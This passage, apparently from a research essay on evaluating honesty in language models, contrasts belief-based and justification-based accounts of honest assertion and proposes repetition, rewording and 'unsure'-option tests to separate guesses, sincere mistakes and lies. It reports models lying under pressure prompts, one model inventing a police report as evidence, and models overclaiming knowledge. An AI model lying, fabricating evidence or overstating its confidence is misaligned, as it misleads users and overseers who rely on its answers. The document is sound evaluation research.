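*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives another reason to excuse the answer. A question to an uncertain agent can be about what it believes, how strongly it believes each possible answer, or what its best guess is. The paper defines honesty for questions about the best guess. A forced choice between True and False is most naturally a request for a best guess, so a model that assigns "True" a 60% probability and answers "True" has answered honestly, even though the strike lasted four days.

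*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to their justification. An unqualified verdict without grounds would therefore be a fault even when it is correct, because it misstates what the model knows. A model can be "frequently correct yet epistemically dishonest" if many of its confident answers are lucky guesses. The paper adopts the term "polite liar" for a model whose training rewarded seeming sincere rather than having evidence.

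The disagreement comes from two rules philosophers have proposed for assertion. One allows people to assert only what they believe, and the other only what their evidence justifies. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested which rule language models expect a speaker to follow, using short situations about a character called Robin. Nearly all the models treated it as possible for Robin to assert that a skywalk is unsafe because she believes it, even against her evidence. This fits the belief rule, but it doesn't show which rule the models follow in their own answers.

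The belief view is too lenient on models that know very little, as Llama-3.2-1B's honesty score shows. It also gives full credit for evasion. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty comes in degrees, and that deliberate evasion or obscurity counts against a speaker even if they never lie.

An honesty test meant to check whether a model's confidence is justified can end up measuring accuracy instead. A rating guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its lowest honesty mark to answers that are confident and entirely wrong. Two models with equally good evidence and equal confidence would get different marks if one happened to be wrong. To measure overclaiming, a test has to compare a model's confidence with its evidence, or with how often the model is right across many claims.

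The justification view is also unfair to a model that had to choose an answer and could not express doubt. The view is much stronger when a model gives false evidence that the task did not require. The model that invented a police report about the killings in Jilin, for example, could have given its verdict without citing one.

If a model believes it doesn't know whether a claim is true, a confident verdict contradicts that belief and is a fault on both views. Some probes can predict, before a model answers, whether it is likely to know the answer, but they may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Some models also misjudge their own knowledge, as Qwen3-8B did when it claimed to know most of the facts in Qian and colleagues' test. This is another honest mistake on the belief view, but still overclaiming on the justification view. Publishing separate rates for lies and for overclaims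 would let readers apply either view.

### Tests that would separate the cases

A wrong verdict on a news claim could be a guess, a sincere mistake or a lie. Researchers could tell these apart by asking again under changed conditions:

| Change | Guess | Sincere mistake | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Verdict often varies | Verdict stays the same | Verdict mostly stays the same while the reason to mislead remains |
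| Reword it | Answers conflict | Answers agree | Neutral answers agree with each other but not with the lie |
| Offer "unsure" | Model should take it | Model keeps its verdict | Model may keep its verdict |
| Remove the reason to mislead | No consistent change | No change | Model returns to its belief |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is the easiest test, but consistent answers alone don't show that it holds a belief. A model that favors the word "True" will give that answer to a claim about Marseille every time, even if it has no belief about the claim. Repetition does show how unreliable a single run can be. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any run contained one, the share of examples with a lie rose from 23.5% to 46.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 13.1% to 35.8% for Llama-3.2-1B.

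Rewording the question reveals a model's preference for a particular word. After asking whether a claim about a port strike is true, a researcher can ask "Is this claim false?", "How long did the strike close the port?" and "When did the port reopen?" If the model believes the port closed for nine days, its answers should be consistent. It has no stable belief about the closure if it answers "true" to both the original question and the reversed one, or gives a different length each time.

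An "unsure" option lets a model avoid giving a verdict when it would otherwise guess. If a model's answers conflict when the question is reworded, but it still gives a firm verdict when "unsure" is available, it is claiming more certainty than its answers support. How often a model chooses "unsure" also depends on the prompt, so researchers should try several versions of the option.

Most popular tests of language models give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that this rewards unwarranted guessing. In the paper's 2025 version, they propose penalising wrong answers and stating in the prompt how confident the model should be before it answers. For a confidence target t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 9 points for a target of 90%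 and 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). On a true-or-false question, the target has to be above 50% to have any effect.

As the target rises, a model that reports its uncertainty honestly should drop its weakest guesses first, and at the 90% target it should be right on more than 90% of the claims it still answers. A model that keeps answering every claim and gets only 60% right is either overclaiming or not following the instruction. To tell which, the researcher can add questions the model can't answer, such as the result of a future coin toss. If the model declines those but still gives firm verdicts on news claims it can't judge, it can follow the instruction and is overclaiming.
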